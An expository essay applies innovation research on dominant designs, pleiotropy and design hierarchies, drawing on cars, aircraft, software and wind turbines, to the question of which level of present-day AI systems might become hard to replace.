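# Nested design hierarchies and which level of an AI system would lock in

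## Dominant designs, and how a present-day AI model is built

A dominant design is a choice of core components that most products of a class share. For example, most cars of the past century have had a combustion engine and a steering wheel, although buyers in 1900 could also choose electric or steam cars. A component is core if changing it alters many of the product's functions at once, a property theorists call pleiotropy, a term borrowed from genetics. Scholars of innovation use the idea of a dominant design to explain why an industry that begins with many rival designs usually ends up refining one.

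The leading AI systems of 2026 also have much in common. They are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Developers set those numbers by gradient descent. The layers mostly follow a 2017 design called the transformer, and training has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. Whether these systems share a dominant design, and how hard it would be to replace, depends on which of these four choices one considers.

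### The 1978 account

Later work starts from a 1978 article in the magazine Technology Review by William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT. They asked how a company's innovation changes as the company and its market mature. Utterback divides this process into three phases in a later chapter, *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, which reprints the 1978 tables.

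In the fluid phase the product is crude, expensive and unreliable, and it sells because it does something that a few buyers badly want. Nobody yet knows which qualities will matter most to the wider market, and Utterback calls this target uncertainty. Research money goes in many directions at once, which he calls technical uncertainty. Factories rely on skilled workers and general-purpose machines, so changing the design costs little. Clark (1985), in *The interaction of design hierarchies and market concepts in technological evolution*, points out that makers and buyers must both be uncertain. If makers knew what each technology could do and buyers knew what they needed, someone would pick the right design at the start and designs would not compete.

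Using the product gradually resolves the doubt. In the transitional phase, at least one design sells well enough for its makers to build specialised machinery to produce it, and most large changes are now to the production process. The specific phase begins when a dominant design forces firms to standardise. The few firms that remain compete on price and continue to innovate in small steps. Their production process fits the product so closely that even a small change to one requires changes to the other.

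Ford's engines illustrate the sequence. Utterback counts five different engines, with two to six cylinders, that the company developed and sold between 1905 and 1909, in a workshop where craftsmen used ordinary machine tools. Ford then introduced the Model T, and within fifteen years it was making two million engines of that one design a year. The light bulb followed a similar path. Its main inventions were in place by 1909, and over the next 46 years small improvements cut the price of a 60-watt bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and raised its light output by 175 percent. Abernathy and Utterback credit minor improvements with more than half of the total economic gain in products like light bulbs, steel and combustion engines (1978 article, extracted in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation*, 2010).

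The theory also predicts that firms will enter an industry in growing numbers until about the time the dominant design appears, and then drop out. American car makers followed this pattern. Utterback counts a peak of 75 in 1923, and 23 of them left or merged in the next two years. But 1923 is fourteen years after the date he gives for the Model T. Either the lag was long or the dominant design came later than the Model T, and it is hard to tell which from the number of firms alone. The date of a dominant design is usually a judgement that historians make afterwards.

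George White, whom Utterback cites, thought one could recognise a dominant design early. It would lift a basic technical limit without imposing a strict new one, make improvements elsewhere in the product more valuable, open new markets, and build on existing operations. These signs are reasonable, but Utterback says only that a dominant design will usually show several of them, so people can still disagree about whether a current design will become dominant. Utterback also labels his tables of phases as hypotheses and describes the historical data behind the model as necessarily incomplete.

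The aeroplane is the most important example here because it exposes a gap in the account. Douglas Aircraft introduced the DC-3 in 1936. It was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, though it was neither the largest nor the fastest aircraft of its day. According to Utterback, commercial aircraft design then saw no major innovation until the jets of the 1950s, while refinements to the DC-3 concept cut the operating cost per passenger-mile by another 50 percent. That depends on what counts as major, since airliners gained pressurised cabins in 1940. The account also doesn't specify what ended when the jets arrived. Jet airliners had new engines and swept wings, but they kept the basic arrangement of fixed wings attached to a long fuselage with a tail behind. One engine design had replaced another, but the design of the aeroplane as a whole survived.

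Utterback's levels are firms in a supply chain. For example, a new machine tool is a product to the company that makes it and a production process to the car maker that buys it. Describing levels inside a product requires a different theory.

### Parts within parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex things very often take the form of a hierarchy, in which a system is made of subsystems, each made of smaller subsystems, down to some lowest level that the observer treats as elementary. The observer chooses that level partly for convenience. An astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary, while a nuclear physicist takes apart the atom. A product's design hierarchy is the description of it as subsystems within subsystems.

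Simon explained why such systems should be common with a parable about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting both of them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added. Tempus then completes a watch in about 44 attempts per million, while Hora completes nine in ten of his subassemblies. Hora does have to complete 111 assemblies per watch where Tempus needs one, but an interruption costs him about five parts of work, against a hundred for Tempus. Simon multiplies the three ratios:

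(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000

So Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon's general point was that complex systems arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build from, though he did not take the specific number seriously as an estimate for biology.

His other idea was near-decomposability, which means that parts interact strongly inside a subsystem and weakly across its boundary. He pictured a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours and between rooms in days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected by the other rooms' average temperatures but not by the differences between their cubicles.

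An aeroplane works in roughly this way. An engine's blades affect one another closely, while the wing's designer mostly needs to know the engine's weight and thrust. Engineers can therefore redesign the blades without changing the wing, as long as weight and thrust stay about the same. Simon's mathematics describes how a system behaves over time, as with the heat in the building. The claim that a product's *design history* has the same structure, with fast change inside the parts and slow change in the whole, needs separate evidence. Simon also allowed that the world may look hierarchic partly because we fail to notice the things that aren't.

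A design hierarchy is a hierarchy of inclusion, so a "higher" level contains the levels below it but need not direct them. In ordinary use, "hierarchy" suggests a chain of command, with a boss at the top and subordinates below. Simon called this special case a formal hierarchy and used "hierarchy" alone for any system of parts within parts. In an aeroplane's hierarchy of inclusion, the engine contains a compressor, which contains blades. In its hierarchy of control, the pilot's commands go to a flight computer, which moves the rudder and the flaps. The two orders need not match. The wing contains the flaps but does not control them, while an engine's electronic controller is one small component among thousands but governs the whole engine's fuel supply.

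Simon also distinguished a blueprint, which describes what a thing is, from a recipe, which describes how to produce it. For a circle, the blueprint is "all points at the same distance from a centre" and the recipe is "turn a compass". People often leave out the recipe when they describe an AI model, but it matters at least as much as the blueprint, because nobody writes the contents of a model by hand.

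### How a language model is made

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random, so the model's predictions are worthless at first.

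Training needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), an experiment with small models of the GPT type, gives the usual one:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(x_t | x_<t ; θ)

Here θ is all the parameters, x_t is the actual token at position t, and x_<t is everything before it. The penalty at each position depends on the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

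Gradient descent then reduces the total. For every parameter, the computer works out how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

The symbol ∇L(θ) is the list of all those slopes, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times with fresh text. The rule requires only that the error have a usable slope with respect to the parameters, so it isn't specific to language or to any particular arrangement of layers.

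Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, a way of arranging a model's layers, in 2017. It is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer, a feed-forward layer, and two other components that keep these layers working properly.

- Attention lets each token gather information from other tokens. The model scores how relevant the others are and gives more weight to those with high scores, so that "river" earlier in a sentence can settle what "bank" means. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of scores.
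- The feed-forward layer processes each position on its own. In the *Emergent Semantic Role* models it expands the numbers that represent a token to four times their count and then shrinks them back.
- Normalisation rescales the numbers as they pass through the stack, so that they neither explode nor fade away.
- Position information tells the model where each token stands, because attention scores by themselves take little account of word order.

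The smallest model in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* has two blocks with two attention heads each, and it represents each token with 128 numbers. Its blocks contain about 0.4 million parameters. Larger models of this type have more and wider blocks.

This is a hierarchy of inclusion: the model contains blocks, a block contains an attention layer, and an attention layer contains heads. It is less clear that the hierarchy is nearly decomposable. In the design, an engineer can replace one kind of attention layer with another and leave the rest unchanged. The parts of a trained model are much harder to separate, because gradient descent has adjusted them all together and each layer's numbers suit the particular layers around it. An engineer might move an engine between two aircraft of the same type, but generally can't move a trained layer from one model to another.

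Developers apply the training procedure in stages. Pretraining comes first: the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, and the result is a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model so that it follows instructions and acquires particular skills. The usual methods are these:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers.
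- In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and a score guides the update. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the model continues training on selected high-quality data or learns to handle longer texts. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the sequence as M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]], where M_rand is the network with its random starting numbers and each stage takes the output of the one before. The nested brackets show the order of the stages in time, and don't mean that pretraining is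 a part of post-training in the way that a blade is part of an engine.

The stages require very different amounts of computation, or at least they did in the past. Türkoğlu cites figures from Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who post-trained GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Pretraining had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Post-training therefore added less than 2 percent to the computation, not counting the cost of collecting human judgements. Even so, raters preferred a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

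Those figures are from an early period of post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger pretraining runs still help. The boundary of "post-training" is a little unsettled. The report includes methods that let a model use more computing power while it answers, but Türkoğlu puts such methods in a separate third stage because they leave the parameters unchanged.

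The training steps and their order vary between models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 16 billion parameters, lists pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of several open models. Among them, OLMo 2 goes through DPO before RL, and Apertus 1.5 uses the reverse order. The developers of OLMo 3 ran three separate lines of post-training from a single base model, and one of them skipped SFT. All of these models still have a pretrained base and a post-trained version.

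### What "today's approach will last" can mean

The sentence sounds like a single prediction about AI, and it contains at least four.

The prediction that AI's design will lock in may mean that developers will keep building AI from neural networks, whatever their layout and however they are trained. A system of explicit, hand-written rules would refute that prediction, but a new kind of layer would not. It may mean that developers will keep using gradient descent to set the parameters, and then the counterexample would be some other procedure, such as random variation followed by selection of the best. If the prediction is about the transformer, the counterexample would be a network that reads text with a fixed-size running memory and no attention. If it is about the two-stage recipe, the counterexample might be a system that learns from its own experience from the start, with no separate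 stage of predicting text.

Some of these predictions could hold while others fail. Every transformer is a neural network, so neural networks will last at least as long as the transformer, and could easily outlive it. A developer could also drop attention and keep both gradient descent and the two stages. Someone who expects today's approach to be gone in ten years and someone who expects it to stay may therefore agree about every system that will be built. Similarly, two people in 1960 could have agreed about the aircraft of the day but disagreed about whether the jet had ended the aeroplane design of the 1930s. To find out whether the two forecasters disagree about the systems themselves, we have to ask which level would become hard to replace, and whether that level could stay the same while the parts inside it kept changing.

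## Core and peripheral components

A design choice is hard to replace when much of the product depends on it. Early definitions measured this dependence by the connections between parts. Tushman and Rosenkopf (1992) and Tushman and Murmann (1998) called a subsystem core if it was tightly coupled to the others and peripheral if it was loosely coupled. *The Architecture of Complex Systems* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2010) illustrates these definitions with watches. The quartz oscillator brought a new dominant design in the mid-1970s because it connects closely to the rest of the watch. A new bracelet affects almost nothing else, so bracelets can change every season without disturbing the dominant design.

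These definitions require each observer to judge what counts as "tightly." They also describe only how parts affect one another, whereas a buyer cares whether the watch is accurate and cheap. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006), Murmann and Koen Frenken based their definition on what the product does.

### A map of components and functions

Murmann and Frenken borrowed the genotype-phenotype map from biology, where it records which genes affect which traits. The biologists Wagner and Altenberg argue that a species' ability to produce useful changes depends critically on this map. For a product, the map records which components affect which functions. It is a table with a row for each component and a column for each function, and a mark in a cell means that changing the component would change the function. A component's pleiotropy is the number of marks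 in its row.

Here is a small invented map for a petrol car:

| Component | Power | Range | Noise | Fumes | Refuelling time | Braking distance | Seat comfort | Pleiotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | 5 |
| Tyres | | ● | ● | | | ● | | 3 |
| Fuel tank | | ● | | | ● | | | 2 |
| Seat covering | | | | | | | ● | 1 |

Murmann and Frenken define a core component as one with high pleiotropy and a peripheral component as one with low pleiotropy. In the example car, the engine is core and the seat covering is peripheral. Core and periphery are the ends of a scale, and the tyres are somewhere in the middle. The range column shows that three components affect the car's range, so a manufacturer can improve it with better tyres or a bigger tank without changing the engine.

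Murmann and Frenken's example is larger, with nine functions and twelve components. One core component affects five of the functions, and an interface affects all nine. An interface is a rule about how parts connect, not a physical part, but it belongs in the table because someone chose it and could choose another, with wide consequences. If a country changed its mains voltage, many appliances would stop working properly. As long as the voltage stays the same, a lamp maker can redesign its lamps without consulting toaster makers.

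A component's pleiotropy differs from its place in the design hierarchy. A car's engine is a core subsystem, but MacCormack and colleagues note that some of its components have little or no effect on design decisions elsewhere in the car. The reverse also happens, as with the small electronic controller that governs an aircraft engine's whole fuel supply. So we can't find the core of a product, including a language model, just by looking for the largest parts.

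### Why changes to core components usually fail

Murmann and Frenken expect core components to stay the same for long periods, for a reason they take from the theoretical biologist Lee Altenberg. Altenberg (1985) suggested that a genome would tend to keep new genes that affect few functions. He worked out the mathematics in *Evolving Better Representations through Selective Genome Growth* (1994), using a version of Stuart Kauffman's "NK" model of evolution.

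In Altenberg's version, an organism has a number of functions, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its fitness depends on their total. A new gene affects some of the functions and replaces the score of each with a random number between 0 and 1. The genome keeps the gene only if the total rises. Suppose the gene affects k functions whose scores now add up to y. Altenberg gives an exact formula for the chance of an improvement, which we can write as:

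P(improvement) = 1 − (1/k!) × Σ (−1)^i × C(k,i) × max(y − i, 0)^k, with i running from 0 to k

C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k. A toy case, which does not come from Altenberg or from Murmann and Frenken, illustrates the formula. A well-made product scores 0.8 on every function. An engineer changes one component, which redraws the score of each function that the component affects.

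If the component affects one function, the new score must be between 0.8 and 1, which has a 20 percent chance. If it affects two, the new scores must add up to more than 1.6. The two scores can be plotted as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points that meet the condition form a triangle in the top right corner with two sides of 0.4, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 / 2, or 8 percent. With three functions, the square becomes a cube, and the corner where the scores add up to more than 2.4 takes up 3.6 percent of its volume. The table also shows the chances when the product starts out worse.

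| Functions affected | Chance of success, each at 0.8 | Each at 0.5 | Each at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 50% | 94% |
| 9 | 0.05% | 50% | 98% |

If every function scores 0.8, an engineer would need five attempts on average to improve a component that affects one function, and 120 attempts for one that affects five. A component that affects all nine, like the interface in Murmann and Frenken's map, would need more than 1,800. A random change to a good product usually makes any given function worse, so a change that affects five functions is unlikely to have good results across all of them at once.

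The other columns show that the penalty on core changes depends on the incumbent being well tuned. If each function stands at 0.5, a random change is as likely to help as to hurt, however many functions it affects. Below 0.5, the product is so poor that changing more of it at once gives a better chance of improvement. High pleiotropy may therefore be no obstacle in a young industry with crude products, which fits the fluid phase of Abernathy and Utterback's account, when makers try very different designs.

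Altenberg saw both effects in a simulation with 31 functions, in which genes were added one at a time. Each new gene affected a random number of functions, from 1 to 31; this number is the gene's pleiotropy. The program discarded any gene that lowered fitness. After keeping a gene, it adjusted the whole genome by single changes until no such change helped. At first, selection favoured genes with high pleiotropy (see the section *Evolved Genotype-Phenotype Maps*). As the functions improved, selection strongly disfavoured such genes, and the average pleiotropy of the genes that survived fell from about 16 towards 1. In comparison runs that kept every gene, harmful or not, fitness rose little once genes covered all the functions.

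Altenberg's result is about adding a gene, but Murmann and Frenken apply it to changing an existing component. The arithmetic applies fairly well to this case too. As *Impact of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Evolutionary Adaptation* (2009) explains, a mutation in an existing gene of the NK model also alters several fitness components, and more pleiotropy makes the effects of single mutations larger.

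A successful change to a component with more functions can also bring a larger gain. In the toy case, a successful change raises the total by 0.10 on average for a component with one function and by 0.17 for a component with five. There is some sign of this in nature. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, analysed mutants of yeast, nematode worms and mice, and found that deleting most genes noticeably altered only a minute share of traits. Jones (2010), in a news report on research with the same three species, adds that genes affecting more traits had stronger effects on each one, so a beneficial mutation could bring a larger gain. In the toy case, the larger gain doesn't make up for the lower chance of success. If the engineer keeps only the successful changes, an average attempt on the one-function component yields about 14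 times as much as an attempt on the five-function component.

The model assumes that each change is judged immediately, which is its weakest assumption when applied to products. In the model, a new gene is rejected before the other genes can adjust to it. A new kind of engine may perform badly in a car designed around the old one, but perform well after engineers have redesigned the gearbox, the cooling and the body. A company with enough money and patience can do that work before it sells a single car. Engineers also don't pick changes at random. The toy percentages therefore support only the narrower claim that a core change to a good product needs more adjustment elsewhere before it improves the product. They don't estimate how often real redesigns succeed.

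### What an industry gains by fixing the core

Murmann and Frenken use gliders to show the benefit of settling a few design choices. A designer chooses one option for each of several dimensions of the glider, so the number of possible designs is the product of the numbers of options, which is 12,960,000 in their example. Fixing four of the dimensions, which have 2,160 possible combinations, leaves 6,000 designs. Someone who built and tested one glider a day would need about 35,000 years to try the full set, but a little over 16 years to try the remaining 6,000.

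Fixing four peripheral dimensions with the same numbers of options would shrink the set of designs just as much, so the size of the reduction doesn't depend on pleiotropy. Fixing the core matters because it can leave choices that the designer can settle separately. This is possible if each remaining choice affects only a few functions and different choices affect different functions. For example, three choices with ten options each make 1,000 combinations, but if the choices don't interact, 30 tests are enough to find the best option for each. If the designer fixes the peripheral choices and leaves the core open, the remaining choices still interfere with one another and can't be settled separately.

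The best glider may not be among the 6,000. Designers who fix the core early search a small region thoroughly but leave more than 99.9 percent of the possibilities unexamined. That can be sensible, even if it means missing a better design.

### Counting links between parts

The older idea that core components are the tightly coupled ones has become more exact since the 1990s. Its main tool is the design structure matrix, a square table that lists the same components down the side and along the top. A mark in row A and column B means that A depends on B, so a change to B may force a change to A.

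*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) gives an example of a system with six components. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. Only E depends on F directly, but a change to F may force a change to E, then to C, and then to A, so four of the six components are at risk, including F itself. A change to A puts only A at risk. On average, a change to one component puts 42 percent of the system at risk, and the paper calls this average the propagation cost.

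Baldwin and colleagues look for cycles of dependency between components. If A depends on B and B depends on A, neither component's designer can finish first, and each may have to redo work when the other changes something. They define the Core as the largest group of components that all depend on one another, directly or through other components. A system has a core-periphery structure if its Core contains more than 6 percent of all components and is at least one and a half times the size of the next largest such group. A system is borderline if its Core contains between 4 and 6 percent of components, and hierarchical if its Core contains less than 4 percent.

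Baldwin and colleagues applied this method to 1,286 releases of 17 programs, including Linux, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The components were source code files, and most links were calls from code in one file to code in another. They classified 67 percent of the releases as core-periphery, 25 percent as borderline and 7 percent as hierarchical. The remaining six releases, all of Open Office, had several cores of similar size. The Core contained 9 percent of the files in the median release, with a range of 1 to 75 percent.

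Programs that do the same job can have very different Cores. Baldwin and colleagues compared five pairs of similar size and purpose, in which one program began as an open-source project and the other inside a company:

| Type of program | Core, open source | Core, commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 3.4% | 69.6% |
| Word processor | 6.1% | 46.1% |
| Spreadsheet | 25.8% | 57.3% |
| Operating system | 6.3% | 28.0% |
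| Database | 7.7% | 48.8% |

Their explanation is that programmers in one building write tightly connected code because they can easily consult each other, which volunteers scattered around the world can't do. The sample has only five pairs and wasn't random, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. At the very least, a program's purpose doesn't determine how much of it is core.

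Pleiotropy and link-counting can identify different parts as core. A car's tyres connect to little besides the wheels, but they affect range, noise and braking distance, so they would rank higher by pleiotropy than by link-counting. In a program, the file that logs errors may have links from hundreds of other files but make almost no difference to what users can do, so it would rank higher by link-counting. Baldwin and colleagues note another difference, that Murmann and Frenken's definition does not account for cycles.

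A computer can count links across thousands of files, so researchers can check whether core parts really last. MacCormack and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that tightly coupled components survive longer and cost more to maintain. They also cite work by von Krogh and by Sosa, each with colleagues, that links tighter coupling to more frequent changes and more defects. These findings can both be true. Programmers may keep a core file for years because removing it would break too much, and keep editing it because changes elsewhere require it.

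### Does the answer depend on the list?

A component's pleiotropy depends on the list of functions, and different people might write different lists. In the map of the petrol car, the engine has a pleiotropy of five and the tyres have three. A buyer in 1960 might not have listed fumes or refuelling time. Without those two functions, the engine and the tyres would each have a pleiotropy of three, and the engine would no longer stand out.

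Splitting a function causes a similar problem. Suppose we replace "seat comfort" with softness, warmth, grip and smell. The seat covering now has a pleiotropy of four, and in the toy case its chance of a successful change falls from 20 percent to 1.7 percent, although the car is the same. The mistake is redrawing the four scores independently. If they always rose and fell together, the chance would still be 20 percent. So two functions should count separately only to the extent that a change can improve one and harm the other. This rule makes the list less arbitrary, but it is hard to apply. Altenberg says of his own model that the traits are usually not directly observable.

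The list of components has the same weakness. If we treat the engine and tyres as one component, it affects all six functions that either one affected. A combined component can never have lower pleiotropy than any of its parts. When we compare levels of a design hierarchy, a broader choice such as "neural network" will therefore look at least as "core" as a narrower one such as "attention layer", before anyone has examined a model. To compare levels fairly, we can use parts of about the same breadth, or look at how much work it would take to replace each one.

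The size of the Core found by counting links also depends on both the system and what we treat as a component. In one version of Linux, Baldwin and colleagues found 118 Core files out of 2,419, or 4.9 percent. Those files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories. If we took directories as the components instead, those eight would all depend on one another through the files inside them, and the Core would be at least 80 percent of the system. MacCormack and colleagues give reasons for choosing files, for instance that managers assign work to programmers file by file, but the percentage still depends on that choice.

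The cut-off points matter less. If Baldwin and colleagues had set the cut-off around 10 percent instead of 5, three of their borderline programs would have become hierarchical, and Chrome and Linux would have become borderline. The 2010 version of the study, with the same number of releases, put the share of core-periphery systems at 75 to 80 percent. The finding that most of these programs have one dominant cyclic group seems safe enough, but an exact share such as 67 percent depends on the cut-off.

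### Redesign can shrink the core

Pleiotropy also changes over time, which is a more serious problem for predicting what will last. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) describe how interactions between genes can change whether a variant pushes two traits in the same direction, pushes them in opposite directions, or has no joint effect on them. Engineers can also reduce a component's reach on purpose.

The Mozilla browser is the clearest case of a shrinking Core. Netscape had developed it as a commercial product, and in 1998 its architects reorganised the code so that outside contributors could work on one part without understanding the rest. The Core fell from 33 percent of the files in April to 15 percent in December. GnuCash, a financial program, grew from 232 files to 449 in a single release, while its Core shrank from 70 files to 16. Apache's Core fell from between 12 and 14 percent of the system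 to about 4 percent after a major redesign. In each case Baldwin and colleagues measured links between files, so the figures don't directly show that any component came to affect fewer functions for users.

In the toy case, a component that affects five functions at 0.8 has a 0.8 percent chance of a successful change. If engineers can redesign it to affect only two functions, the chance rises to 8 percent. So high pleiotropy today is weak evidence that a component will still be hard to replace in ten years, particularly if many people would profit from replacing it.

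But in most of the programs, the Core did not seem to be a target of major redesigns of this kind. Baldwin and colleagues found that its relative size stayed flat in eight of their programs, declined steadily in three and grew in two. Only four showed abrupt breaks, and not all of those were reductions.

Confining a component's effects usually requires an interface, and the interface itself then becomes hard to change. For example, ten parts of a program may each directly access the internals of the code that stores data. If a redesign makes them send requests in an agreed format instead, a programmer can replace the storage code without changing the ten parts, but changing the format would affect all ten. The interface in Murmann and Frenken's map is in this position, with a pleiotropy of nine.

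## Stability at one level and change at the level below

A fixed interface lets engineers change the parts behind it. Similarly, research on dominant designs predicts that once a product's core settles, it stays the same while the rest of the product changes quickly.

1. Most changes to a core component of a good product fail, because they disturb many functions at once.
2. Designers therefore stop looking for alternatives to the core.
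3. Their effort moves to peripheral components, and to the smaller parts inside the core components.

If all three are true, a choice high in the design hierarchy can last for decades while engineers keep replacing what is inside and around it.

The petrol engine is a good example. Steam and electric cars were more reliable than petrol cars before 1900, but Clark judges that petrol had largely won by 1902. That choice set what Clark calls a technical agenda, a list of further problems such as how to start the engine, how many cylinders to use and where to put the valves. The electric car would have set a different agenda, with battery chemistry near the top. Henderson and Clark (1990) point out in *Architectural Innovation* that engineers did not reconsider the petrol engine each time they developed a new car.

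Designers who give up on changing the core could also give up on changing the rest of the product, rather than moving their effort down the hierarchy. In Abernathy and Utterback's model, much of the effort goes into the production process instead, and Clark notes that in the limit changes to both product and process become rare. The parts will keep changing only if buyers still want something that better parts can deliver and someone expects to profit from delivering it.

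### Cycles within cycles

In a technology cycle, makers try rival variants, one variant wins, and makers then refine the winner. Abernathy and Utterback described a single cycle for a whole product. In a design hierarchy, each subsystem can also have its own cycle, and theorists call these cycles nested. Makers may therefore be refining the product as a whole while rival variants of one of its parts are still competing.

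Wind turbines have gone through two such cycles. *How a Product's Design Hierarchy Shapes the Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (Huenteler, Ossenbrink and colleagues, 2016) describes how firms in the late 1970s and early 1980s sold turbines with one, two, three, four or more blades, placed either upwind or downwind of the tower. By 1986 more than half of the firms had adopted the "Danish design", which has three blades upwind of the tower. Virtually all turbines connected to the grid now use it.

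The competition then moved to the power train, which turns the rotor's motion into electricity. Fixed-speed power trains keep the rotor turning at nearly the same rate in any wind. Variable-speed ones let it speed up and slow down, and need electronics to make the output suitable for the grid. Several types competed, most intensely in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One variable-speed type had more than half the market from about 2003 until the data end in 2009.

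This was an incremental change for the turbine as a whole, since a utility still bought a three-bladed machine that did the same job, but it was a change of principle for an engineer who designed power trains. So calling a change "incremental" or "radical" doesn't mean much unless we say which level we're describing.

Henderson and Clark sort innovations by two questions: whether the basic ideas behind the components change, and whether the links between the components change. This gives four types:

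| | Ideas behind the components stay | Ideas behind the components change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a telephone with digital instead of analogue dialling |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan instead of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning instead of a fan |

An innovation's place in the table depends on what we treat as the product. Digital dialling is modular if the product is the telephone, because the new device does the old one's job in the same position. If the product is the dialling device, the same change is closer to radical. Henderson and Clark add that the four types differ by degree, and that few real innovations fit neatly into one cell.

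Flight simulators have kept the same overall design while the technology in their parts has changed. A simulator has long combined a copy of a cockpit, a computer that works out how the aircraft would respond, and a display of the view outside. Makers replaced analogue computers with digital ones, and cameras moving over model landscapes with computer graphics, but pilots still trained on the ground in a copy of a cockpit.

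### Cars and computers

Clark's evidence on cars comes from a list of innovations in the US industry between 1895 and 1940, which he compiled with Abernathy and Alan Kantrow. They recorded how often car makers introduced a new approach to each part of the engine and transmission, and judged how significant each new approach was. Engines led in innovation until the late 1920s, and transmissions led in the 1930s.

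Engines therefore remained the main focus of innovation for about 25 years after petrol became the standard. With the basic principle settled, engineers turned to the parts inside. For several years they worked on the number and arrangement of the cylinders and on starting the engine, while other parts saw little innovation until well into the 1920s. Changes inside the engine could still be large. In 1932, thirty years after the choice of petrol, Ford used new casting and machining methods to sell a powerful V-8 engine at a low price.

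This pattern fits the third premise quite well, although it covers only two subsystems in one country and relies on the researchers' judgement of which innovations mattered. Clark also gives a later example from the early 1980s, when new approaches to materials, fuel delivery and combustion control changed the performance of petrol engines and disrupted established ways of making them, but the engines still burned petrol inside cylinders.

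Computers are the standard example of a fixed interface that let other companies make the parts. IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers that could run the same programs and use the same equipment. Other companies could then make disk drives or memory that worked with IBM's machines. The number of listed companies making computer subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. The computer market also grew enormously in that decade, so the interface doesn't account for the whole increase.

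We can also roughly date nested cycles from the number of firms in an industry, if that number peaks at about the time the industry's dominant design appears. But the date of the peak depends heavily on which firms the compiler includes. On one count, the number of US car makers peaked in 1909 and the number of tyre makers in 1922, which would put the cycle for the part thirteen years after the cycle for the whole. On Utterback's count, the number of car makers peaked a year after the number of tyre makers, which would reverse the order. The thirteen-year gap is therefore weak evidence that the part's cycle came later.

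### Wind turbines, patent by patent

Huenteler and colleagues come closest to testing the argument directly, because they built a pleiotropy map of wind turbines. They asked people in the wind industry which qualities determine the choice of a turbine, then had two professionals mark which subsystems affect each one. The rotor affected the most qualities, followed by the power train, then the tower, foundation and housing (grouped as "mounting and encapsulation"), and finally the grid connection. If the argument is right, inventors should have worked through the subsystems in that order.

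The researchers collected 11,330 inventions patented between 1963 and 2009, linked by 41,268 citations. They weighted each patent by how many chains of citations ran through it, so a patent counted for more if a lot of later work built on it. Two engineers then sorted by subsystem the 494 patents that accounted for 95 percent of the total weight.

Rotor patents had 77 percent of the weight in 1975–79 and 76 percent in 1980–84, but averaged 3 percent over the next two decades. The share for power trains rose from 16 percent in 1980–84 to 91 percent in 1985–89 and stayed at 78 percent or more until the end of the 1990s. Grid connection had the largest share in 2000–04, at 46 percent, and mounting and encapsulation had the largest in 2005–09, at 32 percent.

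Inventors moved from the core towards the periphery, except that they worked on grid connection before mounting, although grid connection affected fewer qualities. The prediction that work moves from larger units down to smaller ones fit the evidence much less well, since the earliest important patents in all four subsystems were for single components. Huenteler and colleagues suggest that inventors could borrow generators, towers and transformers from other industries, and so could start immediately on the details that wind power required.

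The lower-level changes were substantial, because each shift to a new subsystem brought in knowledge from outside the wind industry. Huenteler and colleagues think this gave new firms a chance to enter. If so, the firms that know a settled design best may still lose their advantage, though people often assume they will keep it.

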